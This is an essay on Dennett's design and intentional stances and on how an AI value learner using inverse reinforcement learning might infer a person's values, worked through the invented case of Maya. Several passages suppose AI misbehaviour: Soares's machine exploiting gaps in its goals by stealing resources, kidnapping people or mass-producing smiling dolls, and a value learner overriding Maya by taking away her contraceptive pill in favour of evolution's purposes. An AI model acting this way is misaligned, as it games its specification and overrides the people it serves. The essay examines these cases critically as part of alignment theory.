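# The design stance and the intentional stance toward humans as sources of values

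## What are the design stance and the intentional stance, and what is a value learner?

The design stance and the intentional stance are two ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that its parts do what they are for. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would best serve those desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described both in *Intentional Systems* (1971), along with a physical stance, which bases predictions on a system's physical state and the laws of nature.

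Both the design stance and the intentional stance apply to people. People have hearts for pumping blood and eyes for seeing, and natural selection shaped those parts somewhat as an engineer shapes the parts of a machine. People also want things and try to get them. Usually nobody has to choose between these descriptions, but the choice matters when somebody asks what a person values. Natural selection shaped people, roughly speaking, for leaving descendants, but people want many other things, and some don't want descendants at all. This matters in practice because some artificial intelligence researchers hope to build a value learner, an AI system that finds out what people value and acts on it. Depending on which description of people it starts from, such a system could serve purposes that nobody alive holds.

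### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett's example is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move.

If the opponent has a copy of the program, they can follow its instructions by hand and predict the machine's reply to any move without knowing what the machine is made of. This is the design stance. It treats a system as a set of parts with functions and predicts the system's behavior by assuming that each part performs its function. The reasoning is the same at every level of detail. Dennett's examples range from strategy-generators and consequence-testers, through multipliers and dividers, to transistors and switches. People reason this way about typewriters, when they expect the bell to ring near the margin, and also about things that no one designed, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to make foliage denser. The gardener's case is closer to the human one,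 because people also have working parts but no designer.

Design-stance predictions fail when something breaks. If a transistor burns out, the machine departs from its program in a way the opponent could not have foreseen by studying the program. To predict a breakdown, the opponent needs the physical stance, which relies on knowledge of this particular machine's physical state and the laws of nature. "Nothing will happen when you type, because it isn't plugged in" is a physical-stance prediction. In principle, one could predict a whole game this way, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine prints a move. Dennett calls that "a pointless and herculean labor", because there would be too many variables for any calculator to handle. But the physical stance has the advantage that it doesn't assume anything works properly, so it can predict malfunctions in the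 same way as any other physical event.

The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Dennett suggested that an opponent trying to beat one should instead work out the most rational move for the machine, given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces and defence, weighted in some way), its constraints (the rules and the position) and its information. That information may be as specific as data on the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. This method is the intentional stance, which treats the machine's information as beliefs and its goals as desires.

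Predicting a machine's behavior from the intentional stance requires assuming both that the machine will work as designed and that its design is good. The prediction can therefore fail if the machine breaks down, as a design-stance prediction can, but it can also fail if the machine works as designed and the design is poor. For example, if programmers give a chess computer too low a value for far-advanced pawns, it will fail to stop its opponent's advanced pawns, as its program dictates. An opponent who expects the best move will be wrong each time, but could predict the computer's actual move from the design stance by using the program.

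Dennett also lists some more ordinary problems with predicting the machine's moves. The opponent may not know what information the machine has, the goals may not single out one best move, or the opponent may be worse than the machine at finding that move. The last problem is now the usual one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that programs trained by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human and computer players. Nobody can now predict such a program's moves by working out the best move unaided, but it is still easy to predict that the program will win.

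In the paper, Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour somebody can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thinks the question of whether the computer really has beliefs and desires is beside the point, since the calculation gives the same result whatever one calls the things ascribed. Dennett calls the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can play against the computer from the intentional stance, redesign it from the design stance and repair it from the physical stance.

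Everyone starts by taking the intentional stance toward other people. When a prediction about a friend fails, we usually guess first that the friend didn't know something or wanted something else. We give up the assumption of rationality only after repeated failures, and Dennett observes that we then adopt a kind of design stance. His example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant has stopped reasoning with the patient and works from known patterns of response. The design stance toward people is therefore familiar, but in ordinary life it is a fallback.

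### Value learners and inverse reinforcement learning

Nate Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that programmers could never write a complete list of human values into a machine, and that a very capable machine would exploit the gaps. Told only to cure cancer without harming the patient, it might steal resources or kidnap other people to experiment on. Told to produce as many signs of human happiness as possible, it would do best by making cheap animatronic dolls with smiling faces. Programmers can train a system to recognise cats in videos even though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. A value learner would learn what people care about in the same way, through training.

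The definition of a value learner requires both finding out what its makers intended and acting on it. Soares distinguishes the two because a machine might work out exactly what was intended and still not act on it. Similarly, people learn that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

The machine is supposed to find out what a person values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) defines a value as an outcome paired with a number that represents how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. Values in this sense are facts about a person's psychology, and they can concern things the person has never considered, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom.

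The main method for finding human values is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function an agent pursues from its observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy gives the action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In chess the rewards are obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows what the numbers should be for scrambling an egg. With inverse reinforcement learning, one tries to recover them by watching somebody scramble eggs.

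In symbols, write r(s, a) for the reward of action a in situation s, and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that situation s′ comes next. Later rewards count for less, by a factor β between 0 and 1 for each step. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + β·r(s₁, a₁) + β²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

Forward reinforcement learning computes the best policy from r, p and β. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy, or more often with a record of what the agent did, and looks for an r under which that behaviour would have been the best available. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed using it to teach machines a skill from an expert's demonstrations, and to discover what reward function a "natural system", presumably including a human being, is optimising.

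The largest published application, as far as Rawat and Rust know, is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this function improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

This closely resembles the reasoning of Dennett's opponent at the chessboard, who works out a move from the other player's goals, constraints and information. The reward function corresponds to the goals, the available actions to the constraints, and p, taken as what the agent expects to follow from each action, to the information. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the intentional stance by working out the goals from the moves. It has the same weakness, because it depends on the agent choosing well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*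 (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard method assumes roughly optimal behaviour, which is wrong for anyone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The agent's beliefs also make it harder to infer goals from actions. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the tin.

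### Who is the agent?

In Ben's case, it is unclear what Ben wants, but clear that Ben is the one who wants it. Someone has to settle the second point before using inverse reinforcement learning, because its data are pairs of situations and actions, and recording something as an action requires deciding whose action it is. The raw data from a Google Maps trip are presumably a series of positions on a road. One could attribute those positions to a traveller with preferences, to a car, or to the navigation app whose directions the traveller was following. The engineers sensibly chose the traveller before they ran any algorithm.

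Later versions of the method have the same feature. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's rewards, but the robot doesn't know the human's reward function at the start and has to learn it. The robot can be uncertain about many things, but not about which thing in its surroundings is the human player.

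Soares comes closest to stating the difficulty. Soares imagines a machine with a detailed model of the world. Its builders mark part of that model as the "model of the operator" and write rules for extracting preferences from that part. The marking has to stay correct as the machine learns more. The machine might at first represent the operator as a simple object with a reward function, and later as a changing collection of cells, made of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. The rules must still pick out the right part of the model.

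Drawing the line is hard even in simple cases. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that an observer can't ascribe agency to anything without first deciding where it ends and its surroundings begin, and that there are usually several reasonable places to put the boundary. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the environment, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, a learning program's random-number generator can be placed inside or outside the boundary, and they cite a proof that this choice can change even the program's best policy. Whether a stick counts as part of a person hardly affects what that person values, but a human being contains and belongs to several systems that could be described as pursuing something: the whole person, particular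 circuits in the brain (the subpersonal level, in contrast to the personal level), and the genes, which an evolutionary biologist might describe as if they had an interest in getting copied.

### Inclusive fitness, and the case of Maya

Biologists measure an organism's success by its inclusive fitness, which is its effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. A woman's child carries half of her genes and her full sister's child carries a quarter, so a niece who exists only because of her help counts half as much as her own child. If she raises two children unaided and her help allows her sister to raise one extra child, she scores two and a half. Natural selection favours inherited traits that raised this score in the environments where they spread. It involves no foresight and does not require the organism to care about the score or know that it exists.

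Biologists therefore give two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. An ultimate explanation is about why selection favoured a trait, while a proximate explanation is about what drives the behaviour now, in the animal's body and mind. Maya, an invented 35-year-old woman, will be the example from here on. She takes a contraceptive pill, loves sweets, and is saving money to retrain as a nurse. The ultimate explanation of her sweet tooth is that sugar was a sign of ripe fruit and energy for her distant ancestors, and those who sought it out left more descendants. The proximate explanation is that sweets taste good to her. Both explanations can be true at once, and neither is a less accurate version of the other.

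Proximate and ultimate explanations, though, suggest different places for a value learner to look. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning stays with the proximate side, examining a person's choices and apparent goals. Some people would also use ultimate explanations. The forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes defining "human values" through a science that explains "not only what humans value, but why they value it", in the hope that this will also explain when people's values misfire.

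A value learner could treat Maya as the product of a design process and infer that she values the spread of her genes, and that the pill is a mistake. If it instead treated her as an agent with beliefs and goals, it could infer that she values becoming a nurse, eating sweets and not getting pregnant, and that the pill is helping.

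## Why does treating a person as a designed thing lead to evolution's purposes?

Someone who takes the design stance toward a machine asks what its parts are for. If we ask this about Maya's parts, and then ask it again about each answer, we reach the spread of her genes in a few steps, each easy to accept on its own.

The first step is to divide Maya into parts. Her organs are parts, but so are her taste for sweets and her sexual desire, since she inherited the dispositions behind them from ancestors who had similar ones.

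The second step is to say what each part is for. Nobody made Maya's heart, so this requires a definition of function that doesn't mention a maker. The usual one is the selected-effect definition, on which a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, criticise this account but call it the most widely accepted of those that define functions by their history. As Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, the function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why people still have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise presumably didn't help anyone's ancestors survive or reproduce, so it isn't a function. A failing heart still has the function of pumping, just as a broken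 can-opener is still for opening cans.

Defining functions by history has the odd consequence that two identical hearts can differ in whether they have a function. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a creature that forms by chance in a swamp and matches a living person molecule for molecule. Its heart would pump blood as well as anyone's, but the creature would have no ancestors, so its heart would have no selected-effect function. Ramana concludes that evolution explains how things with functions came to exist, but leaves open what it means to have a function. Maya does have ancestors, so the definition at least gives an answer in her case.

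The third step is to ask what the effect was good for. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) gives the example of good eyesight, which helps an animal survive and therefore reproduce. For animals in dark caves, eyes may take more resources to build and maintain than they are worth, and selection then favours rudimentary eyes or none.

The last step is to keep asking what each effect is for until there is no further answer. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, defines natural selection as the differential reproduction of genes and gene combinations. Selection can't have favoured an effect that made no difference to reproduction, so the final answer is always the spread of genes. This answer follows from the definition of function chosen at the second step and uses nothing that distinguishes Maya from other people, so it would be the same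 for a nun or a father of ten.

### The sweet tooth and the pill

Kingsbury borrows an example from the philosopher David Papineau in which one desire has a series of functions. A desire to eat something sweet has the function of getting the person to eat something sweet. It also has the functions of getting sugar into the body, raising metabolic activity and, ultimately, helping to pass on the person's genes. This is a problem for philosophers who hope to work out what a desire is about from its function, because they have to say which function counts.

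A value learner would have the same problem. If it stops at the first function, it will conclude that Maya wants sweets, and if it stops at the second, it might offer her a glucose drip. The design stance gives it a reason to continue to the last function, because selection favoured the earlier ones only because they contributed to it.

Sexual desire works the same way. It leads to sex, which leads to conception and then to children who carry Maya's genes. The pill interrupts this sequence, usually by stopping her ovaries from releasing eggs. Releasing eggs is a clear example of a selected-effect function, so on the design reading the pill does to Maya roughly what a blocked fuel line does to a car. Her sexual desire still serves its immediate function of leading to sex, but it no longer leads to conception and children, the effects that explain why people have it.

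Maya's sweet tooth isn't broken in this way, since it still detects sugar and gets her to eat it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, points out that evolved mechanisms work only in the kind of world they evolved in. People are very good at recognising faces, for example, but only because faces differ. Identical twins confuse us, and common human cloning would cause a serious problem even if nothing had gone wrong inside anyone's head. Similarly, Maya's sweet tooth works as built, but sugar no longer comes mainly from ripe fruit.

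A value learner that reasoned this way would conclude that it should take away the pill. It would interfere with the sweets only if they reduced the number of children Maya could have and raise, or the help she could give her relatives. It could reach both conclusions without finding out what Maya thinks about the pill or the sweets.

### One method for texts, machines and people

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) defends treating people as designed things. He argues that we interpret texts, machines, organisms and people in the same way, by assuming that the thing is well designed and looking for a purpose that its design would serve well.

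One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. It was almost certainly a planetarium, and the evidence is that it would have worked well as one, because the rotation periods of its wheels fit what people then knew about the motions of the planets. Likewise, if an object would pit cherries badly, that is evidence against its being a cherry-pitter. Biologists who want to know why a bird lays four eggs start by supposing that four is better than three or five, and then work out what would have to be true about food, energy and survival to make it better. Someone who wonders why John turned down a party invitation starts by supposing that he had a good reason.

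With people, the assumption of good design takes the form of an assumption of rationality, and sometimes it fails. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and, on a close call, jerked his thumb up for "out" while yelling "safe". He honestly couldn't say which he had meant. In hard cases like this, he suggests, we should do what we do with other artifacts and consult the designers. "For we are artifacts, after all", he writes, and natural selection designed us as vehicles for the survival of our genes. (Elsewhere he makes the same point with a robot survival machine.)

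Most of what Dennett argues in the paper counts against gene propagation as the purpose of a person, though this sounds like an endorsement of it. He denies that an inventor has final authority over what an invention is for. Once somebody finds a better use for it, what the inventor intended is "of mere historical interest". Old-fashioned irons now make better bookends than irons, and an obsolete mainframe makes a good anchor for a large boat. Turing and von Neumann might have disowned the use of their computing machine for word processing, but it is a marvellous word processor.

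If that is true of irons, it should also be true of sexual desire. Maya, who values it for pleasure and closeness, is like the person with the bookends. Dennett doesn't treat users as the final authority either, since they aren't omniscient and their uses change. He concludes that "What is it for?" need not have a single correct answer. A value learner therefore can't conclude from his method alone that sexual desire is for gene propagation. It would have to add a rule that the original designer's purpose takes priority, and Dennett rejects that rule.

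Some critics think Dennett was wrong to set aside the designer's intentions. Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen argued in *Optimality vs. Intent* (2008) that people do rely on those intentions when they interpret artifacts. León and Lawler (2019) describe their evidence in detail in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*. In one experiment, by Deborah Kelemen, participants saw a picture of an object and heard that someone had built it to stretch clothes that had shrunk in the wash. They also heard that the inventor later gave it to a friend, who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most participants still said that the object was for stretching clothes.

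Archaeologists also pay attention to intentions. Most experts think certain ancient jars found near Baghdad held scrolls, although the jars contain everything needed for an electric cell and someone looking only for their best use would call them batteries. The battery hypotheses failed when tested, either because a necessary component was missing or because chemical analysis showed the expected reaction had never happened.

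The psychological evidence is mixed. In another experiment an inventor tried to make a mop out of nylon strips, which don't absorb water, and participants wouldn't call the result a mop. When a story described many people adopting a new use, participants tended to favor the new use. León and Lawler also think the objection doesn't work against Dennett. In their view, he can say that people imagine a hypothetical designer because this is usually the best way to find out what a thing does well, and that it doesn't matter whether any real designer had those intentions.

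The clothes-stretcher result may explain why we are so tempted to read people as designed things. When we are told that sexual desire was made for reproduction, we are inclined to answer as Kelemen's participants did. But their story included an inventor who wanted to stretch shrunken clothes, and Maya's story has no inventor.

### Two design stances

*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) argues that Dennett used the name "design stance" for two methods, and that the interpreter assumes a designer in only one of them.

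In the teleological design stance, there is an interpreter but no designer, and the interpreter assigns a purpose to a thing and functions to its parts in light of the interpreter's own goals and values. For example, engineers investigating a gas explosion may say that a light switch functioned as a detonator, without suggesting that anyone designed it to set off gas. In the intentional designer stance, the interpreter assumes that another rational agent assigned the purpose and the functions. A door buzzer is for making a sound because its designer meant it to make one.

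Both stances give the whole thing a purpose, but the purpose comes from a different source in each. From the teleological design stance, Maya's purpose depends on who assigns it. A biologist might choose survival and reproduction, a doctor might choose health, and a hospital short of staff might choose nursing. A value learner that took this stance would assign the purpose it was supposed to discover.

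The intentional designer stance avoids this problem. It identifies a purpose that exists independently of the interpreter, so a value learner could be right or wrong about it. But the stance requires a designer, and for organisms Dennett proposes "Mother Nature", his name for natural selection viewed as an agent. Vermaas and colleagues remark that he could have done without her.

Selected-effect functions depend only on what happened in the past, so they seem to let a thing have a purpose without a designer and independently of any interpreter. Millikan understands the design stance in terms of these functions. One predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do, and natural selection counts as designing. She also considers this stance more basic than the intentional one. But selected-effect functions belong primarily to traits. Hearts have a function because selection favoured hearts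 that pumped well over hearts that pumped badly, although it doesn't follow that Maya has one. Similarly, an orchestra's purpose isn't to pay salaries, even if every member is there for the salary.

A designer would close this gap, because an engineer who chooses all the parts of a machine has a purpose for the machine. The inference about Maya's parts doesn't require a designer, but the further conclusion that she is for spreading her genes seems to need one. So it matters whether natural selection is enough like a designer to count as one.

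### Is natural selection a designer?

Dennett's best example is a bird that nests on the ground. When a predator approaches, the bird flutters away as if her wing were broken, and the predator follows her instead of finding the chicks. This is a good strategy because the predator will probably find the chicks unless something distracts it, would like to eat the parent, and will chase her only if it thinks it can catch her. The bird can't have worked this out. In a passage that von Bülow quotes, Dennett asks who did appreciate the reasoning and answers, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

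Von Bülow tries to take the idea seriously by giving Mother Nature beliefs and desires. Suppose she wants the animals in a population to reproduce, and believes that good eyesight will help them. Beliefs are useful in explaining what people do partly because people can be wrong. A driver who wanted to stop but didn't may have mistaken the clutch for the brake. Mother Nature could be wrong about eyesight only if the keen-eyed animals kept dying by accident, such as from lightning strikes. A few might die this way, but it is so unlikely to continue over many generations of a large population that a biologist who seemed to observe it would look for a hidden harm done by the gene for good eyesight. Nobody ever has to explain a trait by saying that Mother Nature mistakenly thought it would help. Since her supposed beliefs always match the facts, we can explain traits by the facts alone.

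Millikan agrees that nothing in natural selection resembles belief or inference. It would add nothing to biology to say, for example, that nature wanted a creature to see and believed that certain optical principles would enable it to. In her view, biologists need to talk about functions but can easily do without talk of nature's wants and beliefs.

Von Bülow doesn't think the design stance suits natural selection either. No process designed it. It is slow and wasteful, its mutations are undirected, and it can't go through a temporary loss to reach a later gain. It has the "function" of producing well-adapted organisms only in the sense that it regularly produces them, and in that sense anything has the function of doing whatever it regularly does. He proposes a more modest selection stance, which treats a process as a filter that persistently favours some quality. On that description, Maya's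 ancestors got through a filter, but nobody had a purpose for her.

He calls his arguments persuasive at best, and he concedes that biologists still need the design stance, and sometimes the intentional stance, to see why a trait helps the animals that have it. But he also shows why it is hard to say what Mother Nature's purpose is. Selection improves both the predator's hunting and the prey's escape, which would be strange for a single designer to do. Within one body, a gene may gain by spreading at the expense of the other genes, while selection, as he describes it, favours organisms that are good at propagating all their genes. So even someone who accepts Mother Nature as Maya's designer would have to choose among these descriptions before saying what Maya is for.

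Dennett defends biologists' use of reasons in the 1990 paper. They could describe every birth and death without reasons, he says, but the description would be enormously cumbersome and would miss the pattern that lets them predict what would happen in other circumstances. Selection seems intelligent because the stupid moves disappeared along with the organisms that made them. The moves that remain succeeded for reasons, even though nothing represented those reasons.

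Dennett (1993) returned to the question in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a reply to the philosophers Ringen and Bennett. Ringen held that biologists can say what selection favoured a trait for without appealing to what Mother Nature had in mind. Bennett held that we can say what an animal has in mind without assuming anything about its evolution. Dennett observes that if both were right, there could be a theory of evolution without minds and a theory of minds without evolution. He thinks both are wrong, because explaining a trait and explaining an action are the same sort of explanation.

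One objection is that engineers have foresight and selection doesn't. Dennett replies that this is a difference of degree. Some engineers are "doltish and habit-bound" and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. Others have brilliant insights, but neither engineers nor evolution respond perfectly to every good reason. Ringen had said that principles of optimal design predict how snails will evolve to respond to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett answers that the snails may not evolve the best response, and that if they don't, the parasites may wipe out their hosts and themselves.

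The point about engineers is fair, but it gives little support to the design reading of Maya. Even a stupid engineer wanted the machine to do something and could tell us what. When Dennett talks about Mother Nature's reasons, he means facts about what helped ancestors reproduce, and he insists that nobody represented them. Calling those facts a designer's purpose would teach a value learner nothing about what Maya is for.

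In an exchange with Dennett, Bennett asked what entitles us to expect that an animal that has behaved appropriately so far will do so in new situations. Bennett answered that evolution, learning, or both might have given it mechanisms that ensure this. Dennett agreed. But if learning can provide such mechanisms as well as evolution can, natural selection is not the only candidate for Maya's designer.

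### Parents, teachers and Maya herself

Upbringing, schooling and culture all shaped Maya, and so did her own efforts. Suppose she used to take three sugars in her coffee and trained herself to like it without any. Then she, rather than natural selection, adjusted her taste to fit a purpose.

Millikan explains how new things can have functions. In her example, as Kingsbury explains it, a chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has sat on before, and its skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has displayed. Selection can't have favoured that pattern, but it did favour the mechanism that produces patterns, because matching the background hides the animal from predators. The new pattern gets its function, hiding this chameleon, from the function of the mechanism, so Millikan calls it a derived proper function.

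Desires work similarly in Millikan's theory. Maya's wish to become a nurse may be unlike any wish her ancestors had, but evolved mechanisms produced it, and those mechanisms have the function of producing desires that help bring about their own fulfilment. So one function of the wish is to get Maya to become a nurse. Millikan argues more generally that the functions of conscious purposes coincide with their contents. Treating Maya as a designed thing can therefore identify what she wants. But someone could still ask what the mechanisms behind her desires are for, which would lead back to her genes.

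The philosopher Justin Garson allows functions that arise in other ways. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), he defines a trait's function as whatever activity caused it to persist or reproduce better than alternatives in a population. "Persist" matters because habits and brain connections don't have offspring, but some of them outlast others. If an animal tries several behaviours and keeps the one that works, Garson counts this as a selection process that creates a function, possibly one without precedent in evolution. On this account, Maya's way of drinking coffee could have a function that began in her thirties.

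Both Millikan and Garson think that things which appear within one lifetime can have functions of their own, though the details are in dispute. Critics object to Garson's use of populations, and Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses Garson's claim that Millikan's theory can't cover behaviour learned through reward.

Culture adds more candidate purposes. In *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, Millikan (2021) considers the purposes of genes alongside those of people and of memes, things that spread because people copy them, such as tunes, proverbs, techniques and values. Trakakis, reviewing her book *Varieties of Meaning* under the same title, summarises her view as putting consciously formed and biological purposes on an equal footing, because all of them come from some form of selection. Smith (2020), in *Purposes,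 Parts, and Persons*, thinks this conflates proximate and ultimate explanation. In Smith's view, a person's intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense and the brain mechanisms behind them in the ultimate sense, so the first doesn't reduce to the second. Neither position gives a value learner grounds for overruling Maya's intention to become a nurse in favour of her genes' purposes.

It may also be hard to tell from the finished product which process designed it. Dennett imagines biologists on Mars who receive four animals from Earth (a cheetah, a barn swallow, a Pekingese and a laying hen) and have to work out which of them breeders shaped. The Martians might notice that the hen neglects her eggs. Breeders have removed her instinct to sit on them, which makes her excellent by their standard but defective by the standard of natural selection. The Martians might also mistake the swallow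 for a pet because it nests in buildings. Every biologist Dennett asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks. If the Martians watched Maya take her pill and study anatomy, they might reasonably guess that somebody had bred her for nursing.

When we say what an artifact is for, we look to its inventor's purpose and go no further back. Can-openers are for opening cans, even though natural selection produced the brain of whoever invented them. If we treated Maya's desires in the same way, we would often stop at her parents, her teachers or Maya herself. To arrive at her genes, a value learner has to pass over all of these and stop at natural selection, and the design stance includes no rule for doing that. A defender of the design reading could reply that natural selection came first and produced all the other designers, including Maya and her parents, but the same reasoning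 would give can-openers evolution's purposes too.

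## Does treating a person as a rational agent lead to her own goals?

The intentional stance doesn't clearly avoid this problem, even though it concerns what Maya wants rather than what her parts are for. A value learner taking this stance looks for beliefs and desires that would make her behaviour rational, but it still needs a first guess about those desires. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett takes his from natural selection.

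### Dennett's distant planet

Dennett imagines a traveller to a distant planet who finds things that move about, multiply, decay and seem to react to events around them. They are otherwise unlike human beings, and the traveller wants to predict what they will do.

If the traveller has reason to think that natural selection shaped the creatures, then they probably respond to common events in ways that help them survive and propagate. The traveller works out what is dangerous and what is helpful to creatures with such bodies, then which goals, weighted in which way, would best serve their survival and propagation, and ascribes those goals to them as desires. Next, the traveller works out what information would be useful to a creature with those goals and ascribes the corresponding beliefs. The predictions then follow as they did for the chess computer.

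If a traveller from that planet used this method on Maya, the first list of her desires would resemble what evolution shaped her to seek. It would include food, safety, a mate and children. It might include sweets, because sugar provides energy, but it would not include avoiding pregnancy.

The first list comes out this way because the traveller has little else to go on, not because Dennett thinks people secretly want to propagate. As with Ben's anchovies, an action shows what somebody wants only if we know what they believe, and vice versa. Dennett names three things that keep this reasoning from being merely circular: the creature's demonstrable needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. Before watching Maya do anything, the traveller has only the first and third, which both point toward survival and reproduction.

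Dennett says that these first conclusions will "always be subject to revision". The traveller can revise them as we revise our guesses about a friend, by attributing different beliefs or goals. Suppose the traveller sees Maya take a pill every morning and learns that it prevents pregnancy. Maya might think it is a vitamin. But she has read the leaflet, she told her doctor that she didn't want to get pregnant, and she goes back to the pharmacy when the packet runs out. A mistaken belief doesn't explain this, so the traveller has to attribute different goals to her. After a few months of such corrections, the list of her goals would include becoming a nurse and would no longer include having a child soon.

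It isn't clear how much revision Dennett expected. He says that the predictions will be reliable enough to be useful "if evolution has done its job", but in his example of a mouse he doesn't ascribe a desire to leave descendants. The mouse sees a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, and everybody knows which way it will go. Dennett ascribes to it desires to eat the cheese and to avoid the cat, which he places under more general desires to eat and to avoid peril. Leaving descendants is the selected-effect function of both, but adding a desire to do so would not have improved the prediction.

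The intentional stance therefore leads to Maya's own goals only if somebody watches her. A value learner that stopped at the first list would reach nearly the same answer as it did using the design stance, even though it described her as an agent.

### Organisms as agents

Some biologists would keep the first list, at least for their own purposes. They often explain an animal or plant by treating it as an agent trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. On this view, a cactus has the goal of surviving, and its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it. This is an intentional reading in Dennett's sense even though nobody supposes that the cactus has a mind, because he doesn't require the beliefs and desires to be real.

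The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this agential thinking in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He distinguishes treating an organism as the agent, as with the cactus, from treating natural selection itself as the agent, as with Dennett's Mother Nature. Wilson, in a review with the same title, reports that Okasha considers the first kind well grounded but thinks the second often goes too far and causes confusion. For example, it encourages people to assume that selection always maximises fitness. Okasha examines several mathematical models that seem to support this assumption and finds that they all rely on conditions that don't always hold, so we need evidence to tell whether a particular trait is the best one available.

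Okasha thinks agential thinking about an organism is justified when the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to "a single overall goal: enhancing the organism's fitness". Some flowering plants fail this test. Genes in their mitochondria, which plants usually pass on through seeds, not pollen, make the plants male-sterile. Male sterility is hard to see as a strategy of the plant, but it helps the mitochondrial genes get into future generations.

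Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can serve every purpose Okasha gives it. If one such gene were enough to destroy it, probably no organism would have it. If unity is a matter of degree, it is harder to say when we should treat the genes, rather than the organism, as agents. Wilson adds that we ordinarily count people as agents despite a good deal of inner conflict.

Maya's inherited traits presumably meet the condition of unity of purpose about as well as any other animal's. A biologist explaining her sweet tooth can therefore reasonably describe her as an agent that seeks inclusive fitness. But unity of purpose concerns how her traits evolved, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent seeking inclusive fitness would do what Maya does today.

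The intentional stance allows two readings of Maya, one as an agent who wants to spread her genes and one as an agent with goals of her own. Calling her a rational agent doesn't settle which reading is right, but the two predict different behaviour, and we can check those predictions.

### Adaptation executors and fitness maximisers

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argued that natural selection makes organisms adaptation executors rather than fitness maximisers. They act on evolved dispositions, such as a liking for sweet tastes, an interest in sex and a fondness for babies, without aiming at fitness. A fitness maximiser would instead choose whichever available action it estimated would best spread its genes.

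A maximiser and an executor would behave much the same in the environment where the dispositions evolved, but differently when the environment changes. A maximiser surrounded by cheap sugar would notice that it no longer needs so much and cut down, while an executor would keep eating.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, give two reasons to expect animals to execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. No animal has full information about how its behaviour will affect its fitness, and the effects may not show up for many generations, so animals rely on imperfect proxies. Selection also fits behaviour to past environments, and human environments have changed greatly since agriculture began.

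Someone could still defend the fitness reading by attributing false beliefs to Maya. In an example from Dennett, we reward a man for pushing the button under the longer of two drawings, then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another. We would expect him to push the button under the line that looks longer, because he still wants to choose the longer line but the arrowheads mislead him. Perhaps Maya wants descendants in the same way, and sweets mislead her because they taste like ripe fruit.

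We can test this by correcting the mistake. If we gave the man a ruler, he would presumably start pushing the right button. But Maya already knows that sweets aren't fruit and that she gets enough sugar without them, and she eats them anyway. The pill is an even harder case for the defender, since Maya takes it because she knows what it does.

### How many children people have

Maya is invented, but real people also have far fewer children than one might expect of fitness maximisers. The total fertility rate is the number of children the average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population steady without migration. The United Nations puts the world average at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a policy note from the bank MUFG, lists the United Nations' 2026 estimates for the 20 largest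 economies. They range from 0.76 to 2.27, and only one is above 2.1.

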